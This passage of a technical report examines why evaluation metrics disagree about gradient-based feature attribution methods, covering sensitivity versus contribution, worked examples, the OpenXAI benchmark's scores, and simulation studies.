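# Why Quality Metrics Disagree About Gradient-Based Feature Attribution

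## What gradient attributions compute and how they are graded

Feature attribution is a technique for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and scores each feature of that input, such as a pixel or the applicant's salary. The score is meant to reflect how much the feature mattered to the output. The simplest method takes the gradient of the output, meaning its partial derivatives with respect to the features. Standard deep-learning software can compute this gradient for any network it can train. Several better-known methods average the gradient or multiply it by another quantity.

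An attribution can look convincing and still misdescribe the model, so researchers have devised many tests. Some software packages collect them, such as *OpenXAI* (2022), which bundles datasets, explanation methods, evaluation metrics and leaderboards. The gradient's results are hard to reconcile because it scores perfectly on some tests with a right answer known in advance and poorly on others, a few of which also have a known answer. The tests may measure different things, the metrics may be unreliable, the supposed right answers may be wrong, or gradients may be poor explanations of nonlinear networks. More than one of these may be true. Tests that measure different things will disagree even on a model with two features, where the scores can be calculated by hand.

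### Four attributions built on the gradient

Write $f(x)$ for the output that needs explaining, for example the score an image classifier gives to the class "gazelle", and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input. The plain gradient gives feature $i$ the score

$$G_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model it is the feature's coefficient, which is the same at every input, but in a deep network it varies with the input. It is also called the vanilla gradient or, when the sign is dropped, saliency. Whether to drop the sign depends on the data. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, possibly because a ball can be dark on a light background in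 one photograph and light on dark in another. The sign carries information in a set of handwritten digits that are always white.

The same paper introduced SmoothGrad as a cure for gradient maps that look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph and moved it in small steps towards a slightly altered copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy was to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

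$$\hat G_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} G_i(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They judged the results by eye, since they had no ground truth for such maps, and settled on noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, with little visible gain beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that puts several families of methods into one notation, add a useful identity. The signed average estimates the exact gradient of a different function, namely $f$ after blurring with Gaussian noise. SmoothGrad is therefore still a gradient, only of a smoother model. (Averaging absolute values breaks the identity.)

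Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative by the value of its feature:

$$x_i \, G_i(x).$$

Smilkov and colleagues explain the multiplication with a linear system $y = Wx$, in which it makes sense to call $x_i w_i$ the contribution of $x_i$ to the total. They also point out the drawback that a feature with value zero always scores zero. If black pixels have the value zero, a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will yield a map with no ball in it.

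Integrated Gradients needs one more ingredient, a baseline $x'$: a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

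The integral averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces it. The extra computation provides completeness, meaning that the scores add up to exactly $f(x) - f(x')$. This follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative. Integrating this rate gives the total change in output, with one term per feature. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to address saturation, in which the gradient can be zero at an input where the function has gone flat, even for a feature that drove the output up to that level.

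### Sensitivity and contribution

The four scores fall into two pairs according to their units. If the output is in dollars and a feature is in years, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are in dollars per year, while gradient × input and Integrated Gradients are in dollars. A score in dollars per year measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the feature changed slightly. A score in dollars measures contribution, as a share of the output or of its difference from the output at the baseline.

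*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the distinction between sensitivity and contribution with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums in two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10. If the investor has put 100,000 dollars into $x_1$ and 1,000 into $x_2$, the contributions are 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, which reverses the order of importance. Neither list is a mistake, since the investor needs the sensitivities to decide where the next dollar should go and the contributions to see where the final capital came from.

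Papers in this literature use the same terms in different ways. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivities "local" attributions and contributions "global" ones, but many other authors use "local" for any explanation of a single prediction and "global" for an explanation of the whole model. "Sensitivity" also has two meanings. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) distinguish the sensitivity of a model, which is how fast its output changes with the input, from the sensitivity of an explanation, which is how fast its scores change with the input. From here on, this report uses "sensitivity" for the model and "stability" for the explanation.

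Unlike a sensitivity, a contribution also depends on a baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where the output is 1. With the baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns half the credit to each feature. With the baseline $(1, 0)$, it assigns all the credit to $x_2$, because only $x_2$ differs between baseline and input. They regard both answers as valid, each relative to its own baseline. The plain gradient at that point is $(1, 1)$ whatever the baseline. Gradient × input is also $(1, 1)$, which sums to twice the output, so it is a rougher measure of contribution than Integrated Gradients when features interact. The two methods give the same result on a linear function with a zero baseline.

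### Two kinds of disagreement

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that methods disagreed. By disagreement they meant that the methods gave different top features, ordered the top features differently, or gave features different signs. Few counted a difference in raw scores as disagreement, since 24 of the 25 considered scores from different methods not directly comparable.

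Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement among six methods, including the four gradient methods above. On COMPAS, a dataset with seven features about criminal defendants, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair. The pattern was broadly the same on a dataset of German loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues describe this as a dichotomy among gradient-based methods. The first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution, which is the likeliest explanation for the split, at least on tabular data. The split is less clear for text and images. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, the plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61 per cent of their top 11 words. For images, the rank correlation between SmoothGrad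 and Integrated Gradients was 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods were not much closer.

The puzzle about the gradient's scores concerns another kind of disagreement, between the metrics that grade explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it strictly. Two metrics $F$ and $F'$ disagree if there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations $e$ and $e'$ of the same output such that $F$ scores $e$ as more faithful and $F'$ scores $e'$ as more faithful. The metrics must rank the two explanations in opposite orders, so a difference in the size of their scores is not enough. Conflicting explanations are necessary for such a reversal but do not guarantee one, since every metric might still score the same explanation higher.

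### What the tests measure

Let $\phi$ be an attribution, and let $T_k(\phi)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores.

A ground-truth test compares $\phi$ with an answer $\phi^*$ known in advance from the data or the model. The measures that Krishna and colleagues wrote down for comparing two explanations serve equally well here, with $\phi^*$ in place of one of them. Top-$k$ agreement is the fraction of top features in common, and rank agreement is the fraction that also sit in the same position:

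$$\frac{|T_k(\phi) \cap T_k(\phi^*)|}{k}, \qquad \frac{|\{\,i \in T_k(\phi) \cap T_k(\phi^*) : \mathrm{rank}_\phi(i) = \mathrm{rank}_{\phi^*}(i)\,\}|}{k}.$$

Top-$k$ agreement is lenient when $k$ is close to the number of features. Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ on COMPAS, which has seven features. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so the lowest possible score was 0.6.

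Removal tests have no use for a known answer. The commonest is the deletion curve, which replaces features by their baseline values in order of attribution, highest first, and records the output after each step:

$$D_j(\phi) = f\big(x \text{ with the features in } T_j(\phi) \text{ set to } x'\big), \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, d.$$

A fast fall is good, and the usual summary is the area under the curve, where smaller is better. Sarpong and Commey also describe the reverse procedure, the insertion curve, which starts from the baseline and adds features in the same order, so a fast rise is good.

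A noise test leaves the features in place and jiggles them. It adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the top $k$ features only and measures the average movement of the output:

$$N_k(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[\,\big|f(x + \varepsilon_{T_k(\phi)}) - f(x)\big|\,\Big].$$

More movement is better, since the top-ranked features are supposed to be the ones that matter. A companion version adds the noise to the remaining features instead, so less movement is better.

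Deletion curves and noise tests use only the order of the scores. Infidelity uses their values. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a forecast. If someone subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input, the attribution forecasts a fall in the output of $I^\top \phi$, each score multiplied by the size of its feature's move. Infidelity is the mean squared error of that forecast:

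$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The choice of perturbations largely determines which attribution has the least infidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that when the perturbation changes a single feature, the attribution with the least infidelity approaches the plain gradient as the change shrinks to zero. They also proved that when the perturbation is a single fixed jump from the input to the baseline, an attribution is optimal exactly when its scores, multiplied by the jump, satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients does.

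The remaining two families do not measure faithfulness, that is, how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. A stability metric looks at how far the scores move when the input barely does. The version of Yeh and colleagues, which they call max-sensitivity, takes the worst case within a radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\phi(y) - \phi(x)\|.$$

Low is good, with an awkward consequence that they state themselves: the best possible attribution by this measure is a constant that ignores the input altogether. A complexity metric rewards concentration, on the grounds that a person can more easily take in an explanation that names a few features. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) turns each score into a share of the total and takes the entropy of the shares:

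$$-\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}.$$

Entropy is zero when one feature has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, $\ln d$, when every feature has the same amount.

### One function through all the tests

The function $f = 3a + b$ outputs 2.3 at the input $a = 0.1$, $b = 2$. The plain gradient is $(3, 1)$, and because the function is linear, the exact SmoothGrad average is also $(3, 1)$. Gradient × input gives $(0.3, 2)$, as does Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero for both features. The first two methods therefore rank $a$ above $b$, and the last two reverse that order.

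| Test | Plain gradient (3, 1) | Gradient × input (0.3, 2) | Better mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement, known answer = coefficients | 1 | 0 | Gradient |
| Top-1 agreement, known answer = contributions | 0 | 1 | Gradient × input |
| Deletion curve | 2.3, 2.0, 0 | 2.3, 0.3, 0 | Gradient × input |
| Noise of standard deviation $s$ on the top feature | about 2.4$s$ | about 0.8$s$ | Gradient |
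| Infidelity, independent noise of standard deviation $s$ | 0 | 8.29$s^2$ | Gradient |
| Max-sensitivity within radius $r$ | 0 | 3$r$ | Gradient |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.39 | Gradient × input |

The scores in the ground-truth rows depend on whether the tester treats the coefficients or the contributions as the right answer. Even a tester who built the model, and so knows it perfectly, has to make this choice, and either option gives one method a full score and the other zero. At $k = 2$, top-$k$ agreement would no longer show the conflict, because both methods would name both features, but rank agreement would still be 1 for one method and 0 for the other.

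Under deletion, the feature with the largest gradient, $a$, is a poor one to remove. Setting it to zero takes only 0.3 off the output, because $a$ was already nearly zero. Under noise, $a$ is the right feature to pick. Gaussian noise has an average absolute size of about $0.8s$, and the coefficient 3 triples the noise on $a$, while noise on $b$ reaches the output unamplified. Because one test removes a feature completely and the other adds noise of a fixed size, they rank the two attributions in opposite orders on this input, which is a disagreement in the strict sense of Shanklin and colleagues.

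The gradient has zero infidelity because it correctly predicts that a perturbation $(I_a, I_b)$ lowers the output by $3I_a + I_b$. Gradient × input predicts $0.3I_a + 2I_b$, an error of $-2.7I_a + I_b$, and the expected square of that error is $(7.29 + 1)s^2$. This result is too harsh on gradient × input, because infidelity multiplies each attribution by the size of the perturbation, and gradient × input already includes a multiplication by the input. Yeh and colleagues warn that attributions of sensitivity and of contribution capture different aspects of a model and should be compared separately. For contributions, they suggest a modified form that compares the attribution itself with the fall in output when a feature is set to its baseline. When features are removed one at a time, this form reverses the ranking. Gradient × input is then exact and has an infidelity of zero, while the gradient,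 read as a list of contributions, is off by 2.7 on $a$ and by 1 on $b$, a mean squared error of about 4.1.

The example also shows a limit of a rule of thumb in the survey by Sarpong and Commey, that infidelity is a test of robustness to noise when the perturbations are Gaussian and a test of feature removal when they are sparse. The rule describes the perturbations correctly, but infidelity with sparse perturbations need not agree with a deletion curve. On a linear function, the unmodified infidelity formula gives the gradient a perfect score of zero for every kind of perturbation, including complete removal, while the deletion curve gives it a less than perfect score.

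The results in the last two rows of the table depend heavily on the function and input chosen, so they are weaker evidence about the methods than they appear. The gradient is perfectly stable here because a linear function has the same gradient everywhere, whereas gradient × input changes with the input, by up to $3r$ if the whole movement goes into $a$. The gradient of a deep network can vary with the input, and the rapidly changing derivatives that Smilkov and colleagues observed would make the plain gradient score much worse on stability. Gradient × input has the lower entropy here because it is more concentrated, dividing its total 13 to 87 while the gradient divides its own 75 to 25. This ranking depends on the input. With $a = 1$ instead of 0.1, gradient × input becomes $(3, 2)$, its entropy rises to about 0.67, and the gradient scores better.

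Moving $a$ to 1 also makes both attributions rank $a$ first, so the deletion curve and the noise test no longer disagree. For positive inputs, the two rankings conflict only when $3a$ is smaller than $b$. Whether they conflict also depends on units. If $a$ is a length in metres, recording it in centimetres would change its value from 0.1 to 10 and the model to $0.03a + b$. The contributions would stay at 0.3 and 2, but the gradient would become $(0.03, 1)$ and rank $b$ first, as gradient × input does. A noise test with the same $s$ for every feature would also rank $b$ first. A sensitivity ranking is therefore meaningful only to the extent that one unit of $a$ and one unit of $b$ are comparable steps.

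This calculation contains no mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished among artefacts of altering the data, faults in the model, and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. None of these problems arises with $f = 3a + b$. The model is a known formula, it is as well defined with $a$ deleted as with $a$ present, and the attributions and their marks are exact apart from rounding.

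*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) notes that such metrics can disagree and proposes rating each one by its diagnosticity, the probability that it scores explanation $u$ above explanation $v$ given that $u$ is more faithful. This works when one explanation is clearly more faithful, for instance when the other is random. But whether $(3, 1)$ or $(0.3, 2)$ is more faithful depends on whether the scores are supposed to describe the effect of small changes in the input or how much each feature contributes to the 2.3.

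So metrics can disagree without any error in the model, the attribution or the measurement, but disagreements may also have other causes. Unlike a linear function, a deep network can saturate, and deleting a feature can produce an input unlike those it was trained on. Either could lower the gradient's scores for reasons unrelated to the difference between sensitivity and contribution.

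## OpenXAI: a benchmark on which the plain gradient scores perfectly

A benchmark that treats a linear model's coefficients as the correct explanation gives the plain gradient a perfect score. *OpenXAI* does this on real datasets. The 2022 release and a later revision, which added datasets and recomputed the results, both evaluate the four gradient methods alongside LIME and SHAP. LIME perturbs the input many times, fits a small linear model to the resulting outputs and reports that model's coefficients. SHAP divides the output among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. A seventh entry assigns scores at random, as a baseline for a worthless explanation.

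All the data are tabular. The revised release has one synthetic dataset and seven real ones, on subjects such as credit, income, criminal records and heart disease. The benchmark supplies a logistic regression and a neural network for the datasets. The revised tables average each metric over 1,000 test inputs.

### Where the right answer comes from

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, and converts it to a probability $p = \sigma(z)$. The paper's main text links ground truth to the synthetic data, but the appendix identifies it as the coefficients $w_i$ of the logistic regression. There was hardly an alternative for the real datasets, since they have no built-in ground truth.

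By the chain rule, the gradient of this model is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = w_i\,\sigma'(z) = w_i\,p(1-p).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive and the same for every feature, so the gradient is a rescaled copy of the coefficients. Six metrics compare an attribution with the coefficients. Two are the top-$k$ agreement and rank agreement defined above (*OpenXAI* calls top-$k$ agreement "feature agreement"), and two more are the same metrics with the added requirement that the signs match. The other two are Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the whole ranking, and pairwise rank agreement, which is the fraction of feature pairs that both lists put in the same order. All six depend only on order and sign, so the gradient must score 1 on every input, even if the coefficients are random numbers and the model was never trained.

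The results on HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 home-equity credit applications with 23 features, follow from the algebra. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad score 1.000 on all six metrics. Gradient × input scores 0.599 on pairwise rank agreement, where guessing scores 0.5, and 0.205 on feature agreement. SHAP scores almost the same, at 0.603 and 0.195.

The synthetic data were meant to offer a richer kind of ground truth. The generator places clusters of points far apart and draws separate weights between −1 and 1 for each cluster. A random mask then keeps each feature with probability 0.25, so on average five of the 20 features determine the labels in a cluster. The paper includes a proof that if the features are independent, the clusters well separated and the planted answer unique in each cluster, then the most accurate possible model relies on the same top features as the data. The argument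 is that anyone could replace a model with different top features by a more accurate one. (Whether a model that someone has actually trained behaves this way is a separate matter.)

However, the agreement scores for logistic regression must compare the gradient with the model's own coefficients, not with these planted weights. The gradient scores 1.000 on the synthetic data as well, but a logistic regression has one set of coefficients for all clusters, so its gradient ranks the features in the same order everywhere and could not match several different planted orders.

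| Method, logistic regression on synthetic data | Pairwise rank agreement | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Prediction gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.096 |
| LIME | 0.950 | 0.822 | 0.433 | 0.096 |
| Gradient × input | 0.877 | 0.555 | 0.210 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.854 | 0.544 | 0.181 | 0.086 |
| Random scores | 0.503 | 0.155 | 0.052 | 0.047 |

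In the table, methods that measure sensitivity score higher than methods that measure contribution. LIME gives the coefficients of a local linear model, which are sensitivities with some sampling error. Gradient × input and SHAP give contributions, which also depend on the feature values. How much this lowers their scores depends on how unequal those values are. If every feature had the same value, gradient × input would also score 1.000. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset about financial distress, gradient × input has a pairwise rank agreement of 0.499, no better than guessing.

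In the first release, the plain gradient had a feature agreement of 0.957 on HELOC, 0.923 on a dataset of adult incomes and 0.857 on COMPAS. These datasets have 23, 13 and 7 features, and the scores equal 22/23, 12/13 and 6/7. The metric was the area under a curve from $k = 1$ to $k = d$, where $d$ is the number of features. A flat line at height 1 has an area of $d - 1$ over that range. Dividing this area by $d$ gives the reported scores, so the plain gradient got the maximum score on all three datasets, although that maximum was below 1.

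The plain gradient did fall short on sign agreement in the 2022 tables, scoring 0.469 on HELOC while LIME scored 0.929. But the derivative of $p$ always has the same sign as the coefficient, so the benchmark must have scored something slightly different, such as absolute values, or the gradient of the opposite class's probability, in which every sign is reversed. The 2022 tables would have misled readers into concluding that gradients get the direction of an effect wrong in this model. In the revised tables, the gradient scores 1.000 on signs too.

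### Integrated Gradients without the multiplication

The perfect score of Integrated Gradients needs a separate explanation, because the standard formula does not give it one. For logistic regression the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i \int_0^1 \sigma'\big(z(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $z(\alpha)$ is the weighted sum at a point on the path from the baseline to the input. The integral is again positive and common to all features. With a baseline of zero, the scores are therefore proportional to $x_i w_i$, exactly as for gradient × input, and the two methods would have to get identical marks on all six metrics. Integrated Gradients would have had 0.599 on HELOC.

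Leaving out the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ makes the attributions proportional to $w_i$ and yields a score of 1.000. The only other way to get that score on every input is to use a baseline that differs from the input by the same amount in every feature, which nobody would choose. *OpenXAI* takes its gradient methods from Captum, an open-source library whose *Integrated Gradients* reference page describes an option to multiply by this factor. The option is on by default, and turning it off gives what the page calls local attribution. Given the scores, *OpenXAI* almost certainly turned it off.

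Without the multiplication, Integrated Gradients is an average gradient, which measures sensitivity and no longer satisfies completeness. This also explains why two sets of results on COMPAS appear to conflict. Krishna and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input and disagreed with the plain gradient. In the benchmark's COMPAS table, Integrated Gradients matches the plain gradient perfectly, while gradient × input has a pairwise rank agreement of 0.622. Both procedures are called Integrated Gradients, but the leaderboard has no grade for the version that Sundararajan and colleagues defined.

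### The prediction gap is a noise test

The benchmark's prediction-gap test doesn't require a known correct attribution. It perturbs the top-ranked features and records the average change in the predicted probability, with a larger change counting as better. For logistic regression on HELOC, the plain gradient scores 0.076 and gradient × input scores 0.046. The gradient's higher score is not independent support for it, because the test perturbs features without removing them.

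Suppose instead that the test adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$ to the features in a set $T$. The weighted sum $z$ then moves by a Gaussian amount with variance

$$s^2 \sum_{i \in T} w_i^2.$$

The average change in probability increases with this variance, so no choice of $k$ features can do better than the $k$ with the largest coefficients, which are the features the gradient ranks highest. Removing features by setting them to zero would usually favour gradient × input, as it did for $3a + b$, because removing the features in $T$ moves $z$ by the sum of their products $w_i x_i$.

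The published numbers are consistent with adding noise to features, not with removing them. The gradient leads on HELOC, on COMPAS (0.058 against 0.033) and on Give Me Some Credit (0.024 against 0.013). So for logistic regression, the prediction gap rewards the same ranking as the agreement metrics, and the gradient's lead on it adds little evidence. The prediction gap also distinguishes between methods less well than the agreement metrics do. On a dataset of German loan applicants, all six methods tie at 0.026 and random scores get 0.011, although gradient × input puts only 46.5 per cent of feature pairs in the same order as the coefficients.

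The neural networks are more informative, since they have no coefficients to serve as an answer and the gradient is not guaranteed to score best. On the synthetic data, HELOC, COMPAS, adult incomes and Give Me Some Credit, the plain gradient comes within 0.003 of the best prediction gap. For the HELOC network it scores 0.081, while gradient × input scores 0.046, barely better than random scores at 0.042. The exception is the German network, where gradient × input scores 0.065 and the gradient 0.056. So the gradient is still a good guide to which features these small networks are sensitive to when noise is added, but the tests don't measure what would happen if the features were absent.

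### Why SmoothGrad looks almost random

On stability the benchmark separates two methods that it grades as equally faithful. Its metrics compare an input $x$ with nearby inputs $x'$ that receive the same predicted class. Relative input stability takes the worst case of

$$\frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x) - \phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\big\|(x - x')/x\big\|},$$

with the divisions inside the norms done feature by feature and a small floor under the denominator. Relative output stability puts the relative change in the predicted probability in the denominator instead. The revised tables give both on a logarithmic scale, and lower is better.

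For logistic regression on the synthetic data, the plain gradient scores 2.49 on input stability and 0.85 on output stability. SmoothGrad scores 9.69 and 11.25, not far from the 11.58 and 12.34 of random attributions. If the logarithms are natural, SmoothGrad's relative change on the input metric is more than 1,300 times that of the plain gradient, which is odd because SmoothGrad is designed to smooth the gradient.

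The formula for SmoothGrad on logistic regression narrows down the cause. Averaging over $n$ noisy copies gives feature $i$ the score

$$w_i \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma'(z + w^\top \varepsilon_j).$$

The average is the same positive number for every feature. With infinitely many copies it would vary smoothly with the input, and SmoothGrad should be at least as stable as the plain gradient. When the number of copies is finite and each input gets fresh noise, the average also contains a sampling error that does not shrink as $x'$ approaches $x$. Suppose sampling alone makes two runs differ by 5 per cent. If the neighbouring input is 0.01 per cent away, the ratio is about 500, and halving the distance doubles it. Using the same noise for both inputs would remove the effect.

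Fresh sampling noise is thus enough to explain the result, and it is hard to see another explanation in so simple a model. A comparison of the two releases also supports this explanation. In the first, SmoothGrad had much better input stability than the plain gradient for logistic regression on HELOC (−3.72 against 2.12), but in the revised tables its stability is much worse (10.00 against 2.75). The mathematics of the method did not change between releases, so the reversal must come from how the scores or the metric were computed.

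The same formula explains how SmoothGrad can score close to random on stability and perfectly on agreement. Sampling noise multiplies all its scores by the same factor without changing their order or signs, so a user who looks up the five most important features would see the same five every time. The stability metric measures a change in overall scale that most users would ignore.

### The case for the gradient as the standard

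The standard is not arbitrary, even though the gradient meets it by construction. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) argue in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* that for a differentiable classifier with continuous features, an attribution must match the gradient to be faithful.

They start with signs. A positive score should mean that a small increase in the feature raises the output and a small decrease lowers it, and a negative score the reverse. They prove that the gradient always meets this condition, and that no attribution that meets it can give a feature a sign opposite to its partial derivative. For sizes, they ask that the scores forecast the effect of a small change $h$ in the input:

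$$f(x + h) = f(x) + h^\top \phi(x) + e(h), \qquad \frac{e(h)}{\|h\|} \to 0 \ \text{ as } h \to 0.$$

The error $e(h)$ has to vanish faster than the step $h$, because if it only had to vanish, any scores would pass for a continuous model. The gradient meets this requirement by the definition of a derivative, and no other scores do. If $\phi$ and $\phi'$ both met it, subtracting one equation from the other would show that $h^\top(\phi - \phi')$ also vanishes faster than $h$ in every direction, which is possible only if $\phi = \phi'$. A looser condition, that changes in output be proportional to the scores, also admits positive multiples of the gradient. The coefficients of a logistic regression are such a multiple, which gives a principled basis for using them as the benchmark's ground truth.

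The guarantee holds only near the input. Potyka and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier of a single feature, $\sigma(x^2)$, which could flag readings far from normal in either direction. At $x = -0.5$ the output is about 0.56 and the derivative about −0.25. Moving to $x = 0$ lowers the output to 0.5, as the sign of the derivative implies. Moving on to $x = 1$ raises it to 0.73, whereas a linear extrapolation from $x = -0.5$ gives about 0.19. No single score could give the correct direction for both moves, so they consider local faithfulness the most anyone can ask of an attribution when the model's output rises in some places and falls in others.

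They also answer the complaint that gradients are noisy. In their view, the problem arises mainly with discrete data such as words and pixel values, where even neighbouring inputs are a step apart and the model's output may change abruptly between them. An explanation of such a model should change abruptly too. Requiring smooth scores makes sense only if the model is smooth, and averaging the gradient over a region can suggest a steady trend where the model has none. This is a fair point against stability metrics, but the theory doesn't cover image and text models, which much of the dispute is about.

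Their experiment used logistic regression on three datasets with continuous features, about forged banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes. The banknote model's four coefficients were −10.240, −7.508, −7.001 and 0.284. For one banknote, the gradient was −0.536, −0.393, −0.366 and 0.015, with each value about a nineteenth of the corresponding coefficient. They then averaged the rank correlation between scores and coefficients over the test inputs.

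| Dataset | Gradient | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.166 |
| Banknotes | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.073 |
| Breast tumours | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.272 |

Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP does not capture the behaviour of the classifier at all. This conclusion is stronger than the numbers support, since correctly computed contributions would also deviate from the coefficients whenever feature values differ. The gradient's results were certain in advance, as they were in *OpenXAI*.

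For neural networks with five hidden layers, they had no coefficients to compare with, so they measured how closely the other methods matched the gradient. LIME's rank correlation with the gradient was between 0.84 and 0.94, and SHAP's was below 0.3. They still preferred the gradient, because its scores have a clear meaning and involve no sampling, but they did not call the other methods wrong. They concede that whether scores should represent the local growth of the function is "a philosophical question".

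## A simulation in which the gradient passes one ground-truth test and fails another

*OpenXAI* uses a model's coefficients as the right answers, so no method can beat the plain gradient. A simulation allows more than one kind of right answer, because its designer writes the rule that generates the data and so knows both which features the rule uses and how much each one adds to a particular outcome. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, graded attributions against both. The plain gradient scored about zero in one test and, for linear effects, nearly perfectly in the other.

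The outcome in their data is a sum of separate effects plus noise:

$$y = \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \varepsilon.$$

Some effects are linear, with $g_j(x_j) = \beta_j x_j$, and others are nonlinear. No feature changes the effect of another, so $g_j(x_j)$ can serve as the true effect of feature $j$ in each instance. A neural network learns to predict $y$, and the attribution methods then explain the network.

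Koenen and Wright sort these methods into four groups. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad describe how sensitive the prediction is and use no reference input. Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use a reference fixed by the method. LRP passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT let the user choose the reference. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation at the reference input. The last group, which includes DeepSHAP, averages over many reference inputs to approximate Shapley values.

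### Correlation with the true effect

The correlation test has 12 features and 200 repetitions. For each feature, it correlates the attributions with the true effects across instances. A method does well if it gives a feature high scores where the feature raised the outcome and low scores where the feature lowered it. Koenen and Wright found that the plain gradient's correlations were around zero, with negative values for binary features.

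If a feature has the linear effect $2x$, its effect is −2 at $x = -1$ and 6 at $x = 3$, but the gradient is 2 everywhere. The correlation between the gradient and the effect is undefined, because the formula divides by the gradient's standard deviation, which is zero. A trained network gives a defined correlation only because it fits the effect imperfectly. Its gradient might vary between 1.98 and 2.02, and the correlation then depends entirely on whether that variation follows $x$. A gradient that is within 1 per cent of the true coefficient everywhere can therefore have zero correlation with the effect.

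The negative correlations for binary features probably have a similar cause. When a feature is always 0 or 1, training determines how much the output changes between those two values but doesn't constrain the slope at either one. If the network's response is steep at 0 and levels off towards 1, the slope is shallower where the effect is present, which makes the correlation negative whether the effect is positive or negative.

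When a feature's effect is curved, the gradient does vary, but it doesn't always track the effect. The gradient of $x^2$ is $2x$. The correlation between $2x$ and $x^2$ is about 0.97 if $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2, but zero if $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. In the second case, the correlation is zero because $x$ and $-x$ have the same effect but gradients of opposite sign.

Methods that measure contribution have a much easier time. In a sum of separate effects, the formula for Integrated Gradients simplifies to

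$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j).$$

The baseline $x'_j$ only subtracts a constant, which does not affect the correlation. If the network had learned the rule perfectly, Integrated Gradients would score 1 with any fixed baseline. This test is therefore almost no help in judging whether the user picked a good baseline.

Gradient × input shares this immunity only for linear effects. Suppose the effect is $x^2$, with $x$ between 0 and 2, and the analyst subtracts the mean of 1 before training. Gradient × input becomes $2x(x - 1)$, which is 0 at $x = 0$ and −0.5 at $x = 0.5$, although the effect is larger at the second point. The correlation falls only slightly, from 1 to about 0.98, but the drop comes entirely from a change in how the data were recorded.

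### Picking ten features out of twenty

The selection test measures how well a method identifies the features that have any effect. Ten of the 20 features have an effect, and the method nominates ten. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of nominated features that have an effect) and recall (the share of features with an effect that the method nominates). Because both groups contain ten features, precision, recall and F1 are equal. Guessing scores 0.5 on average. Over 500 repetitions, plain gradients scored nearly perfectly for linear effects.

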